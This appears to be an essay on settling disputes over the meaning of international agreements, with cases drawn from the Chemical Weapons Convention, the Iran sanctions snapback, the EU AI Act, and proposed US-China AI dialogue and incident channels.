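A treaty with many parties can let them decide together what a disputed term means. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Its parties disagreed for years about whether this covered spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics. In 2002, Russian forces pumped such drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died.

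On 1 December 2021 the convention's annual conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using these drugs in aerosol form was inconsistent with law enforcement. The objectors, who included Russia, China and Iran, argued that the convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement as long as their types and quantities suit that purpose. In their view, the decision added a new prohibition, which required an amendment to the convention.

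The choice of procedure mattered because an ordinary decision on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, while a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal had 85 of 95 votes, or 89%. Supporters had to describe the decision as an interpretation and opponents as an amendment, so the parties were again arguing about meaning.

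The objectors also had some support in general treaty law. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, a later agreement on a treaty's meaning must be between its parties, and only about 44% of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 parties voted for this one. In a 2014 case on whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat as such an agreement resolutions that Japan, the state they were cited against, had not supported. Russia can therefore keep its reading, but a government that sprays these drugs in future can no longer claim that nobody objected in advance.

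### The automatic return of sanctions on Iran

Negotiators can also write a clause that takes effect unless someone stops it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers and the EU, and Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return by themselves.

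The clause left open who could use it. The United States quit the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected this reading. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes in September, and the 30-day period ended.

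| Question | Britain, France and Germany | Iran, China and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Had the three gone through the deal's own dispute process first? | Yes, they had invoked it in January 2020 | No, they had never completed it |
| Could they use the clause after keeping sanctions that they had promised to lift in 2023? | Yes, because Iran had broken its limits first | No, because they had broken the deal themselves |
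| What was the position after 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire? | UN sanctions were in force again | The resolution had ended, and Iran was free of UN sanctions |

The two groups of states interpret the same resolution so differently that a shipment one considers illegal is legal to the other. The drafters had removed the veto but had not named anyone to decide whether a notification was valid. The clause did not produce an answer that all the parties accepted, but it still had a large effect because European governments restored their own sanctions.

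### Courts and the two European texts

A court can settle what a rule means for everyone under its authority. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model in the EU and defends the release by arguing that only the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses should count. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the judges reject the company's reading of the Act, other developers cannot safely rely on it either.

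Court challenges can take years. The European Commission fined Google over its Android system in July 2018, and the General Court ruled on Google's challenge in September 2022. A developer can release several generations of models in four years. Until the court rules, the Commission's reading mostly prevails in practice, because a company that ignores it risks a larger fine.

The Framework Convention provides much less for settling disputes. If country C objected to country D's voluntary code for recruiters, C could negotiate with D or ask the Conference of the Parties for a non-binding recommendation. D could not then complain, as Russia did in 2021, that a majority had amended the treaty, but C would also gain less from a recommendation in its favor.

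The answer would differ if C and D were both EU members. The convention requires EU members to apply EU rules among themselves, and the Court of Justice can interpret treaties the EU has joined. Its rulings would not bind Norway or Ukraine, so parties to the convention would have different ways to settle the same question.

### The maritime model

The United States and China would not accept a foreign court's ruling on their AI programmes, so proposals for settling disputes between them focus on consultation. Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model, under which American and Chinese officers meet to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both see some value in it.

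The United States and China signed the maritime agreement in 1998. China suspended meetings under it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year, according to UA.News' *США и Китай согласовали повестку морских групп на 2027 год*. The latest talks ran in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, alongside the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed a code for unplanned encounters at sea and agreed on an agenda for 2027.

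The maritime agreement between the United States and China has a less encouraging record on questions of meaning. The law of the sea gives foreign ships and aircraft freedom of navigation and overflight up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. The United States reads this as allowing military surveillance there, and China does not. An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in that zone in 2001, and Chinese vessels obstructed an American surveillance ship in 2009. After 28 years of the agreement, the two governments still read the rule differently. Their officers can still agree on how close a ship or plane may come, which lowers the risk of a collision whoever is right about the law.

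An AI dialogue could work the same way. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese government website, officials could stop the agents and exchange technical records without first agreeing whether the United States had broken a promise.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

Regular meetings help little in a crisis if one side stops talking. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the 2001 collision. China also left a separate line between the two defence ministries unused during Pelosi's visit and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, though it had not formally suspended the line in either case.

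Another drawback of the defence line is that calls require 48 hours' notice. If American officials asked for a call on the Monday when the company in the earlier example discovered that its model's weights had been stolen, they would speak to their Chinese counterparts on Wednesday.

Elmgren and Koh would therefore put an AI channel in civilian agencies and keep it active through routine exchanges. The State Department might run the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of advanced models. China's foreign ministry might run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

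Routine use of an incident channel would make it more likely that someone competent answers, but it would not remove the main reason calls go unanswered. In 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues to show its anger, and the officials who staffed them had no say in the decision. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, was more hopeful. He told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, though he thought its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

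### Exchange or negotiation

Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue in which officials would work out shared definitions, pass on warnings, routinely exchange information on risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

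The reviews would probably do most to expose differences of interpretation. If the United States had not reported the break-in at the Chinese website, China could ask why, and the answer would show what American officials think "incident" means.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a more modest approach in which technical experts share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks. The experts would not bargain or even aim for shared norms. Each side would act because it thought the measure sensible for itself. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example of this, with two governments announcing a policy that each already favoured.

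There is a good case for starting with an exchange outside negotiations, because officials who are not bargaining have less reason to hide how their governments interpret a term. But an exchange can only reveal a difference in interpretation. To resolve it, the two governments would have to negotiate common wording, even on a technical subject, as the American and Soviet commissioners did in 1978.

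### Who would speak for each government?

Even willing governments need officials who understand the models and can make commitments on their behalf. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the people with power.

On the American side, CAISI has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Its standing in Washington is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks with China and has the president's confidence, but he has a small staff and his department has little background in AI.

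An executive order of June 2026 further complicates interpretation. It sets up a test of whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous enough to warrant government review, but the threshold is classified, so American officials might not be allowed to tell Beijing which models they consider dangerous.

China's foreign ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration has more authority, but no Chinese body has both power over advanced models and specialised knowledge of their risks. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although some of its members do. Asia Society also warns that the two sides may talk past each other if one treats AI safety mainly as cyber defence and the other asks for access to models to evaluate them.

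American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, however, describes the Americans as generalists too. The accounts disagree about who attended, but both support sending people with technical knowledge together with people who can make decisions.

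### The dialogue so far

The new dialogue began in the trade talks. On 24 September 2026, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had recently discussed AI there for the first time, according to the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily (*商务部*, 2026). The presidents then announced the dialogue and the incident channel, with the next meeting due in November.

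In November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that China and the United States had confirmed the 27th as the date of their AI dialogue. It said their teams had met in person and online to discuss the agenda and who would attend. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, lists the autumn's military talks and mentions none on AI. Because the article is about defence, the omission is only weak evidence that the dialogue did not happen.

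United Daily News also describes the channel as one for "major" AI emergencies. The September announcements referred only to "incidents", but by November Bessent had spoken of "serious" ones. If the newspaper took the word "major" from officials, the two sides may be converging on a higher threshold for a call, but the word may equally be a journalist's paraphrase.

Military talks have gone further. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two armed forces are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times reports that differing views within the American administration have slowed it. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and have done so at least once, but have published neither a shared definition nor a ruling on a disputed case.

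Keeping AI in the trade talks gives the AI dialogue two senior sponsors who already know each other, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. China has cancelled military meetings over a visit to Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks over an export ban.

### Matching the route to the agreement

Consultation is the only realistic way to settle disputes over the Shenzhen understanding, since nobody outside the two governments knows exactly what they agreed. It would work better if officials wrote down each interpretation they agreed on, as the 1978 commissioners did, so that their successors could not reopen it as easily. The Framework Convention's parties can settle disputes through their Conference, preferably by consensus, because a recommendation that a third of them oppose would persuade few of the others. Courts are well suited to disputes over the EU's rules,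 where a public authority already has power over the companies.

A treaty that limited training computation would probably need to combine methods of settling disputes. Technical experts could decide how to count synthetic data, and an automatic penalty could apply to a state that refused inspection. Given the quarrel over Iran, the drafters should specify who may trigger the penalty, which steps must come first, and who decides whether the trigger was valid.

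The Seoul pledge has no procedure for settling disputes over its meaning. The companies could appoint a small panel to give opinions on its wording and promise to publish a reply to each opinion. A company could still reject an opinion, but it would have to give its reasons.

Where no procedure exists, a signatory can protest, reciprocate or leave. In the dispute between A and B over untested models inside A's laboratory, a protest would have little downside for B. It would put B's reading on record and prevent A from presenting B's silence as agreement, but A might ignore it.

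B could reciprocate by running untested models in its laboratories. That would remove A's advantage, but it would double the number of places where an accident could happen, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. B could also claim a material breach and suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, but it would then have to show that its reading of "deploy" was right. Or B could retaliate in another field, for example by withholding chips or test results, which avoids the safety problem but may start a wider quarrel.

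As a last resort, B can leave the treaty, but A would then no longer owe B a test of any model, even those A releases to the public, which both had always agreed the treaty covered.
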